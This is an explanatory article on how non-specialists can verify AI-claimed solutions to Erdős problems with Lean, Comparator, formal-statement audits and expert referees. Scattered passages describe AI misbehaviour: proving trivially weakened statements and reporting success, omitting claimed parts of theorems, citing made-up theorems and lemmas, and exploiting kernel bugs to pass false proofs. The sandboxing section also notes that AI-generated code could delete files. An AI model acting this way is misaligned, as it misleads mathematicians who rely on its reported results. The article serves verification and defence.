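One tool covers all of these defects. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, launched Comparator in June 2026, according to the history on Lean FRO's *About* page. It takes two files. The first contains a formal statement that the checker trusts, with `sorry` where the proof would go. The second is the submission, which should contain the same statement with a real proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

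1. Comparator compiles the trusted file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can change, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the submission, so that any program hidden there runs inside the sandbox.
3. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on, and rejects the submission if anything differs.
4. It rejects the submission if the proof uses an axiom that the checker has not permitted.
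5. It replays the submission through the kernel from scratch, ignoring whatever the first compilation reported.

For the theorem about even numbers, the trusted file would contain the first three lines. A submission that added the assumption *a* = *b* would fail at step 3, even if its proof were valid.

The guarantee holds only if the sandbox is secure, the kernel is correct, and the checker has not already compiled the submission on the same machine, since the submission could then have altered the trusted file. The trusted statement must also express the intended problem. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports that all six kernel checks in Comparator Live accepted a deliberately misstated version of a famous conjecture about primes.

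Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The trusted file then leaves a blank for the answer, and a submission could fill it by restating the question, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a separate check of the answer. A non-specialist can usually do this by reading it. If the question was whether a conjecture holds, the answer should be `True` or `False`.

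### Running the check

None of the steps below requires the checker to read the proof.

1. **Get the statement from somebody other than the solver.** Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* library has statements for many Erdős problems.
2. **Use a machine with nothing valuable on it**, such as a rented or virtual one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, points out that AI-generated code could in theory delete all your files.
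3. **Build the project.** Lean's build program is called `lake`. The command `lake exe cache get` downloads a ready-made copy of Mathlib, and `lake build` compiles the rest. It should finish without errors or warnings.
4. **List the axioms.** In a new file that imports the project, write `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. Lean should list no axioms beyond `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.
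5. **Recheck the proof with other kernels.** The command `lake check` repeats the check with the official kernel inside a sandbox, and `lake check --paranoid` adds four others. Both arrived with Lean 4.35.0 in October 2026. For an older project, `lean4checker --fresh` replays the proof through the official kernel only.
6. **Run Comparator on a fresh machine**, with the statement from step 1.
7. **Keep a record** of the exact version of the files, the version of Lean, and the output of each command.

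The Lean version matters because each release comes with its own kernel. By default, a project from early 2026 builds with a kernel that has bugs the developers have since found and fixed.

A checker who finds this too technical can ask someone who knows Lean but not the mathematics. Such people are easier to find than specialists in a given problem. The Lean FRO runs Palomar, a public registry that checks proofs and publishes the exact statement each one proves, with reviewers' comments.

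Very large formal proofs need more powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. It compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### FrontierMath Erdős: grading without graders

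FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for Epoch AI, uses this check instead of human graders. Comparator marked all 340 attempts in the first run, published in September 2026. By contrast, the second round of the *First Proof* project used thirty expert referees to judge 39 informal submissions. Adamczewski and Bloom kept the model and the checker in separate containers without network access and passed only the text of the proof between them, so a model would gain nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

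A model could prove either the conjecture or its negation, and each attempt was limited to 72 hours and the $300 budget. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by disproving Problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving Problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The four models that scored 0% were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra's results on the same problem varied. Across all its attempts, it solved Problem 74 six times out of six, for as little as $47, but Problem 1 only twice in four. A low score under a fixed budget therefore doesn't show that a problem is beyond the model. Epoch AI also reports 172 failed attempts on the problems Astra never solved, which suggests that most of those were beyond it.

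By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The 17 include the problems Astra solved for Epoch AI, but the total is not comparable with Astra's 3% because other solvers did not have to keep to the benchmark's limits.

A drawback of automatic grading is that Comparator gives no credit for a correct argument that the model failed to put into Lean. *First Proof*'s referees, by contrast, could ask for minor revisions to a nearly correct proof.

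### Correct arguments without a Lean proof

Putting an argument into Lean can take far more work than writing it down. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture (Problem 90) filled 18 pages, and its formal version runs to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to a single deep theorem, which the paper could cite but the Lean version had to prove from first principles because Mathlib lacked it.

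AI has reduced the time people need to spend writing formal proofs. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took roughly 20 years of human work for some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Nearly half of the resolved Erdős problems in Willems's October count have no formal proof. The absence of a Lean proof is therefore only weak evidence that an argument is wrong, especially in a field that Mathlib covers poorly. But without one, ordinary mistakes can more easily go unnoticed. According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code, and OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error.

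Lean code can mislead too, because a formal proof proves only its own formal statement. For about 38 of the papers with code, that statement is not the paper's main theorem. The code also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its informal proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair or replace it. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is still true, so the mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know the answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper.

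### Bugs in Lean itself

The kernel is a program, and its reputation suffered in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture, a famous open problem, states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

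The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel dropped certain parts of a complicated definition before checking them, so an invalid expression in those parts could go undetected. That was enough to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

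Comparator would have accepted the file too, because it relied on the same kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. The false proof needed both bugs to pass both kernels.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* release notes (2026) describe three further ways to prove a contradiction, all of which an OpenAI researcher found with the company's internal models. The next table shows how nanoda handled the four bugs.

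| Bug in the official Lean program | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (July) | Yes, in a version a week old |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions (September) | No |
| Missing check on an expression's type (September) | Yes |
| Overflow in a memory counter (September) | No, since it does not run on Lean's own runtime |

A second kernel, like a second AI reviewer, helps only when it catches errors that the first misses. Two of these four bugs got past both kernels, although one did so only with an outdated copy of nanoda. But kernels have a large advantage over AI reviewers, because once someone finds a bug, the developers can remove it for good.

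Another bug was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof of a few lines, so a screenshot of check marks is poor evidence that a proof is correct.

All four bugs in the table require an input built for the purpose, so a proof written in good faith will not trigger them. They matter here because AI systems write many of the proofs and are also good at finding such bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which includes new kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes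 the argument slightly circular, and con-leche could still be affected by faults in the compiler that built it. A translation into another programming language, con-ron, guards against those faults.

Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so there is little reason to skip this step for a typical Erdős problem. But De Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

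### Certainty and understanding

Some mathematicians object to formal proofs even when they are flawless. David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about mathematics, argues that people cannot always read a proof that Lean can check, so mathematicians lose the insight a new proof normally brings. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) presents his argument and a reply from François Charton of the company AxiomMath, who thinks AI can translate proofs into Lean and back into a sketch, a list of lemmas or ordinary prose.

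Bessis is right that the kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't explain why the result is true. An outsider who has run every check on Astra's disproof of Problem 1 knows that the conjecture is false but may have no idea why. But a formal proof can be hard to read even when the underlying argument is clear. The solution to Problem 1196 that Price obtained from GPT-5.4 Pro takes less than a page, and the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman admired it as the kind of proof Erdős would have said came from God's own book.

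Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Few people could meet this standard for most of the mathematics they rely on, and a non-specialist checker cannot meet it at all. Realistically, such a checker has to choose which authority to trust, and Lean has the advantage that anyone can repeat its check. Hales cares most about the reliability of mathematics, and on that view a repeatable check achieves much of a proof's purpose.

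Bastounis and colleagues' example exposes a weakness in Charton's reply. The prose beside a Lean proof can describe a different argument from the one in the proof, and so can a translation that an AI system produces afterwards. Someone reading the translation must still judge an informal proof, though they know that the theorem is true.

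## Whether the formal statement says what the problem says

Lean and Comparator can check that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what Erdős wrote, so somebody has to compare the two. When news spread in November 2025 that Aristotle had solved Problem 124, Buzzard wrote in Nguyễn's thread that, before anyone got excited, someone who cares about Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct.

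A misformalisation is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the written problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes five steps between a written problem and a reported success, and the kernel provides certainty only at the step where the proof is checked.

Reading the formal statement is usually far easier than reading the proof. The statement of Problem 728, explained below, has nine short clauses, and a reader who knows what factorials and logarithms are can work through it. An informal account of the proof uses 14 lemmas and a fair amount of number theory. Comparing a formal statement with the original problem gets harder when the statement relies on definitions its author wrote specially for it, because the reader has to check those too. Most Erdős problems concern whole numbers, sets and graphs, so their statements need few such definitions.

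### Common traps

Some of Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics, and a small change in a formal statement can alter its meaning completely.

| Trap | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") | `∀ n, ∃ m, m > n` means that every number has a larger one (true). `∃ m, ∀ n, m > n` means that one number is larger than all numbers (false). |
| Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero | `3 - 5` equals 0. |
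| Division by zero gives zero | `1 / 0 = 0` is true. |
| Empty or trivial cases | "Every member of *S* is prime" is true if *S* has no members. |
| "Infinitely many" weakened to "one" | `∃ n, P n` needs one example. `∀ N, ∃ n > N, P n` needs infinitely many. |
| A definition that differs from the usual one | Lean's natural numbers start at 0, while many authors start at 1. |

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how two of these traps affect the standard theorem that a continuous function *f* on a closed interval (or any other compact set) reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y*. With the quantifiers swapped, for every *y* there is an *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), which is trivially true because *x* can be *y*. Another version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The false version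 does less harm because nobody can prove it, whereas an AI system can prove the trivial one in a line and report a success.

*Formal Conjectures* gives many examples from its library. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and it required coefficient *i* to be odd for every natural number *i*. In Lean, the coefficients of 1 + *x* are 1, 1, and then infinitely many zeros. Zero is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition, and any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been true only because there were none. The contributors fixed the definition by checking coefficients only up to the polynomial's degree.

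A Mathlib definition can also mean something different from what its name suggests. Problem 274 is about splitting a group (a set with an operation such as addition) into non-overlapping pieces, and the first Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`. When the pieces are subgroups, `Partition` requires only that they generate the whole group, not that they cover it. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 generate all the whole numbers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 5.

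### Problem 728

Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus. It concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *a*. For example, 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440, so *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6 qualify, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by 2. The problem is how large this excess can be.

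The loose wording took small positive numbers ε and *C*, and asked for infinitely many such triples where *a* and *b* are at least ε*n* and

*a* + *b* > *n* + *C* log *n*.

Here log is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly (log 100 is about 4.6). Setting *a* = *b* = *n* satisfies the conditions trivially, because both products equal *n*!·*n*! and *a* + *b* = 2*n* exceeds *n* + *C* log *n* for every large *n*. The first Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* followed the loose wording, so it was just as trivial.

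People on Bloom's site reconstructed a question that Erdős might plausibly have meant by adding an upper limit. For small ε and any 0 < *C* < *C*′, are there *a*, *b* and *n* with *a* and *b* greater than ε*n*, the same divisibility, and

*C* log *n* < *a* + *b* − *n* < *C*′ log *n*?

The library's current entry, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, states this in Lean. The table lists the statement's clauses in order, one per row. The symbol `∧` ("and") joins the clauses in the last five rows.

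| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `True ↔` | The answer to the following question is yes |
| `∀ᶠ (ε : ℝ) in nhdsWithin 0 (Set.Ioi 0)` | For every sufficiently small positive real number ε |
| `∀ C > (0 : ℝ), ∀ C' > C` | and for all real numbers *C* and *C*′ with 0 < *C* < *C*′ |
| `∃ (a : ℕ) (b : ℕ) (n : ℕ)` | there are natural numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that |
| `0 < n` | *n* is not zero, |
| `ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b` | *a* and *b* are both greater than ε*n*, |
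| `a.factorial * b.factorial ∣ n.factorial * (a + b - n).factorial` | *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, |
| `a + b > n + C * Real.log n` | *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than *C* log *n*, |
| `a + b < n + C' * Real.log n` | and by less than *C*′ log *n* |

#### Testing the statement

The statement includes the natural-number subtraction `a + b - n`, which Lean would evaluate as 0 if *n* were larger than *a* + *b*. A later clause rules this out by requiring *a* + *b* to be greater than *n*. The cases *n* = 0 and *n* = 1 are harmless too, because log *n* is 0 in both (Lean defines log 0 as 0), so *a* + *b* would have to be both greater than and less than *n*.

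The original problem requires infinitely many triples, while the Lean version requires only one, but the two are equivalent here. Each solution has a ratio (*a* + *b* − *n*)/log *n* between *C* and *C*′. If some *C* and *C*′ had only finitely many solutions, we could choose a narrower range between them that contained none of those ratios. The Lean statement applies to the narrower range too, so there would have to be another solution, which is a contradiction.

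The upper limit doesn't remove every trivial solution. Whenever *a* = *n*, both products equal *n*!·*b*!. For example, *n* = 100, *a* = 100, *b* = 5, ε = 0.01, *C* = 1 and *C*′ = 2 meet every condition, because ε*n* is 1, which is less than *a* and *b*, and *a* + *b* = 105 lies between 100 + log 100 ≈ 104.6 and 100 + 2 log 100 ≈ 109.2.

The statement is still nontrivial because ε is chosen first, and there must then be a solution for every *C* and *C*′, however small. If ε stays at 0.01 but *C* = 0.01 and *C*′ = 0.02, a solution with *a* = *n* would need *b* to be more than 0.01*n* and less than 0.02 log *n*, so *n* would have to be less than 2 log *n*. No such *n* exists, because *n* is always more than 2.7 times log *n*. The same argument works for any other ε once *C*′ is small enough, so a proof has to find solutions of another kind.

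If *C* and *C*′ were introduced before ε, the statement would be trivial. For any *C* and *C*′, some large *n* has a whole number *b* between *C* log *n* and *C*′ log *n*. Setting *a* = *n* then gives a solution for every ε smaller than *b*/*n*. A reader could easily miss this change because the statement would still contain every clause.

#### How AI systems proved it

On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, by Nat Sothanaphan, the proof settled one reading of a vague problem, and people on the site agreed to call it a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had identified as intended. GPT-5.2 Pro's reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle turned the new argument into a second Lean proof. Lean had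 accepted both proofs, and the site's users treated them differently only because they proved different statements.

The proof looks for solutions with *b* = *m*, *n* = 2*m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so that the excess is *k*. The divisibility holds if, for every prime *p*, the number of carries when you add *m* to itself in base *p* is at least the exponent of the highest power of *p* that divides any of the numbers *m* + 1, …, *m* + *k*.

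The example above has *m* = 3 and *k* = 2, so the numbers to check are 4 = 2² and 5. Adding 3 to itself takes two carries in base 2 (11 + 11) and one in base 5, which is enough. With *m* = 4 and *k* = 2, the numbers are 5 and 6, and 6 is divisible by 3. But 4 is written 11 in base 3, and 11 + 11 = 22 takes no carries. The proof therefore doesn't cover this case, and 6!·4! does not in fact divide 8!·2!. The rest of the argument counts how often such failures occur for *m* from *M* to 2*M*, and shows that when *M* is large, some *m* in that range has enough carries for every prime at once.

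KoishiChan, who had found earlier solutions to several other problems claimed as solved by AI, searched the literature and found none for this one. But Pomerance had already used the method, which relies on carries, in a 2015 paper to show that for any fixed *k*, *m* + *k* divides the central binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*) for almost all *m*. The new proof lets *k* grow with log *m* and needs a more complicated divisor. People from the site asked Pomerance about it on 11 January, and he replied that his own argument should give a similar result with one extra lemma. That lemma turned out to be identical to one in Sothanaphan's account.

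Pomerance then wrote a note in which *k* can be as large as *e* to the power 0.8√(log *m*). If log *m* is 100, that is about 3,000, far more than a small multiple of 100. Tao attributed the lack of earlier solutions partly to the faulty wording, since people had reconstructed a sensible version only a few months before. In a later post, he noted that the AI-generated solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists Problem 728 among "open but minor" problems that yielded to known methods, which seems fair.

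### How often formal statements are wrong

Several groups have compared formal statements with the originals. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal, translated into Lean by hand. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined a well-known set of competition problems. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) gave Aristotle 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő; the post also advertises the author's own translation system. *The Faithfulness Gap* includes a pilot study of AI translations of graduate-level analysis, and *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from its library.

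| Source | Share of statements with an error |
|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures* | At least 14% |
| *The Faithfulness Gap* | 19% |
| *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* | 22% |
| igorrivin | 33% |
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | About 40% |

These figures overstate how often a misformalisation produces a false success. Of the 14 faulty statements in *Formal Conjectures*, seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than they should have been. But the sample contained no open problems, and about a third of it was simple test statements, so the rate for open problems may well be higher.

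The 11 faulty *Annals* statements had all passed human review. AI audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found the mistakes, and the researchers corrected them before releasing the collection. In seven other cases, the audits found that the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

Aristotle produced accepted proofs for 97.6% of the textbook problems, but igorrivin judged only 67.3% of the statements correct. One problem says that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way if you can put them on both pans. Aristotle proved that there is a way, but left out the claim that there is only one. At least two other failures were less deceptive, since a checker would immediately notice that the output contained supporting lemmas but never stated the main theorem.

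*Formal Conjectures* also sorts the 291 misformalisations its contributors have fixed by cause. In 252 of them (87%), the written problem was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in the translation. Another 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 from faults in the source itself, including the one in Problem 728. A non-specialist who carefully compares the written and formal statements has a reasonable chance of catching errors in the largest group, such as a missing condition. The *Annals* paper reports 511 fixes in the same library by 2 October 2026, presumably because it counts them differently, but neither total shows how many errors remain.

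### Nine statements, seven problems

A single Erdős problem can have several formal statements, which makes results hard to count. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 353 formal Erdős statements then in the library. The agent used Gemini to write proofs, Lean's error messages to correct them, and DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof to fill in smaller steps. It resolved nine of the statements, or 2.5%.

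The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem covers only the problems the agent solved. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300 (an illustrative figure), the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine statements resolved. Failed attempts probably cost more than successful ones, because the agent kept going until it reached a limit. A much simpler agent later proved all nine as well, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

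The nine statements belong to seven problems. In the following table, the status of each problem comes from Adamczewski and Bloom.

| Problem | What the agent resolved | Status of the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | A variant whose disproof also settles the original | Settled |
| 125 | The problem | Settled |
| 152 | The problem | Settled |
| 846 | The problem | Settled |
| 741 | Both parts | Marked solved, but the first part depends on the meaning of "density" |
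| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

To measure the density of a set, you look at what share of the numbers up to *N* belong to it as *N* grows. For the set of numbers with an odd number of digits, the share is about 91% at *N* = 999 but only 9% at *N* = 9,999, and it keeps swinging between these values. So this set has no density in the ordinary sense, but its upper density is about 0.91 and its lower density about 0.09.

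The first part of Problem 741 starts with a set *A* for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether you can always split *A* into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The agent first showed that the answer is no for ordinary density. The site then changed the problem's wording to "upper density", and the agent showed that the answer to that version is yes. If the site had chosen lower density instead, the agent's work would not have settled the problem.

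The wording of Problem 125 changed in a similar way, from "density" to "lower density". The agent answered that the lower density is zero, which also rules out a positive ordinary density, so the change mattered less. The new wording is easy to spot in Lean because the statement contains `lowerDensity`.

DeepMind's experts compared each formal statement with the original problem only after the agent had solved it. This order saved work, because they had to read nine statements closely instead of 353. But an error that makes a statement false or much harder may go unnoticed, because the agent never solves that statement and so nobody checks it.

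### Safeguards

Someone other than the solver should write the formal statement, ideally before the solution exists, so that nobody can adjust it to fit. When AI systems produced results on the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, *Formal Conjectures* already had statements of both that the formal proofs could use.

Google DeepMind released the library in May 2025, and anyone can contribute. It now has 7,559 statements, and 3,424 of them concern Erdős problems, including variants and tests. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution. They increasingly use language models to compare it with the source, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the statement. But the trivial version of Problem 728 also came from this library, so a checker should still read the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 formal statements for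 their benchmark from the library. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

Small proved test cases can expose a bad definition. About 36% of the library consists of statements that test definitions or establish their basic properties. A checker can have an AI system prove such tests in Lean, but the choice of cases matters. The faulty definition of "powerful" in the previous section would pass a test on 8 = 2³ and fail one on 9 = 3². The library also proves that the even numbers have density one half, but this test can't detect a mix-up between ordinary, upper and lower density, because all three are one half for that set.

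Tsoukalas and colleagues built such tests into another experiment. Gemini translated 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences into Lean. Before attempting each conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. The researchers still reviewed the results by hand before counting 44 conjectures as proved.

A checker can also ask an AI prover to disprove the statement. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) reports that the AI prover Aristotle proved 111 of the 220 statements it was given during a plasma physics project and disproved 28. The disproofs took a median of 29 minutes, and many revealed a missing condition. This test catches statements that are false by mistake, but not true statements that are too weak.

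A checker can get the Lean statement translated back into prose without knowing Lean. They give the statement and any special definitions to an AI system that has not been shown the original problem, and ask for a literal, clause-by-clause translation. They should first remove comments and rename the theorem, because otherwise the system may recognise "erdos_728" and write out the original problem instead of translating the statement. The checker then compares the translation with Erdős's wording, especially the order of "for every" and "there is", and considers what happens when each variable is 0 or 1 and when each set is empty.

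A single AI verdict on whether two statements match is weak evidence. *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating research mathematics into Lean, accepts a statement only if it passes four independent checks. For most of its test problems, these include comparing the statement with both the original prose and a trusted version in another formal language.

The most thorough check is a second formalisation. Another person or AI system translates the written problem without seeing the first version, and then somebody tries to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. Lean's kernel can check that proof. If the attempt fails, the step that can't be proved often shows where the statements differ. The proof of equivalence must not use the solution, because any two true statements are logically equivalent, even if they are unrelated.

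Agreement between two translations does not help if both started from the same faulty wording. Two people who translated the loose version of Problem 728 accurately would have produced equivalent statements, and *a* = *b* = *n* would have satisfied both.

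## What expert reviewers do and how to reach them

Nearly half of the resolved Erdős problems have no Lean proof, and even a Lean proof of the right statement doesn't establish that the method is new or the result important. In both cases a checker needs a specialist who has worked for years with the kind of mathematics the proof uses.

### What specialists notice

A specialist often knows where a proof will have to be hard before reading it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises referees' reports on AI solutions to ten research problems. One problem was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution quoted a published result as true everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions in a set of probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the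 main difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

Specialists also know what nobody has proved. In a problem about weighted coin tosses, the same model relied on a lemma it attributed to the literature. A checker who opened the cited papers would not have found the lemma, but might have assumed that the model had only cited the wrong papers. The referees recognised that a small change to the lemma would turn it into a form of an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as another famous conjecture that has been unproved for almost 40 years.

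When a proof has a gap, a specialist can estimate how hard it is to fill. The First Proof editors gave referees a test. A proof needed only minor revisions if the referees were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error and that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise it needed major revisions or deserved rejection. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a solution. Another solution depended on a "fact" that appears nowhere in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas for one.

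A non-specialist could have caught some of the errors the reviewers found and saved them the trouble. One solution cited a real paper for a made-up theorem that was equivalent to the problem. Another stated two inequalities about boxes that cannot hold at every size. Doubling every dimension of a box multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so each inequality fails after enough doublings or halvings.

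### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*, because most points have one neighbour to the right and one above.

Erdős did better by changing the scale. In the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid by a factor of five, those 12 neighbours are at distance 1, and there are nearly 6*n* pairs. Distance √325 gives 24 neighbours, since 325 = 1² + 18² = 6² + 17² = 10² + 15². Choosing the best distance for each *n* gives about

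*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement does much better. More precisely, he expected that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs is below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

OpenAI's model disproved this in May 2026 by proving that, for some fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large *n*, there are arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs.

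Nobody could confirm this by drawing the points. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the construction in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for *n*^ε to reach even 2. The mathematician Will Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). The best proven upper bound, from 1984, has exponent 4/3, so the true exponent is still unknown.

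#### How the construction works

Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. To find distances that occur often, he kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

In each of these systems, the numbers that play the role of whole numbers form a grid in a space with many complex coordinates. A suitably scaled copy of this grid contains special steps that have length 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each grid point in a bounded region gives a set of points in the plane, and any two whose grid points differ by a special step are exactly 1 apart. The number of points and the number of special steps both grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. Each point therefore has, on average, at least some fixed power of *n* neighbours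 at distance 1, which keeps the exponent above 1.

The hard part is finding number systems that keep growing and have enough special steps, without their grids becoming too sparse. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, which number theorists already knew, provides them.

#### How nine mathematicians checked it

The experts best placed to check the proof were the ones who knew its main tool. Two OpenAI researchers asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the solution because he knew the theory behind this theorem. He had little experience with the unit distance problem, but wrote that it "did not take long" to convince himself that the solution was correct. Two of his eight co-authors on the companion paper, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never seen the problem before. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about the problem but wrote that he lacked the background in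 algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

The nine authors wrote a shorter, simpler and somewhat more general version. The model's argument needed many primes that "split", meaning they factor completely in the larger number systems. Sawin noticed that one is enough. The paper's example builds the number systems from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the prime that splits is 101. The theorem then requires 5 + 1 to be at most 5²/4, which holds because 6 is less than 6.25.

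For 101 to be suitable, each of the numbers −1, 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 must differ from some square by a multiple of 101. For example, 10² = 100 is −1 + 101, and 45² = 2,025 is 5 + 20 × 101. The squares of 35, 44, 18 and 29 work for the other four, in that order. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it takes an expert to know that these are the right conditions.

Bloom describes the model's original proof as completely valid. Shankar found it "quite well written up", although people had by then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. The companion paper calls the argument "unnecessarily subtle" in one place, and its authors could not tell why the model had chosen a slightly more awkward family of number systems. Wood complains that the text did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas.

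Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the checking went smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages. He wrote that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been longer.

The specialists could also explain why people had missed the construction. Most had been trying to prove the conjecture. Anyone looking for a counterexample would naturally have tried replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one. Sawin showed that this only gives Erdős's bound again, so they would have had no reason to expect a sequence of growing systems to do better.

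They were more divided about its importance. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and gave a qualified yes. He said it shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but offers none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sawin tried to extend the method to two related problems and found serious obstacles in both.

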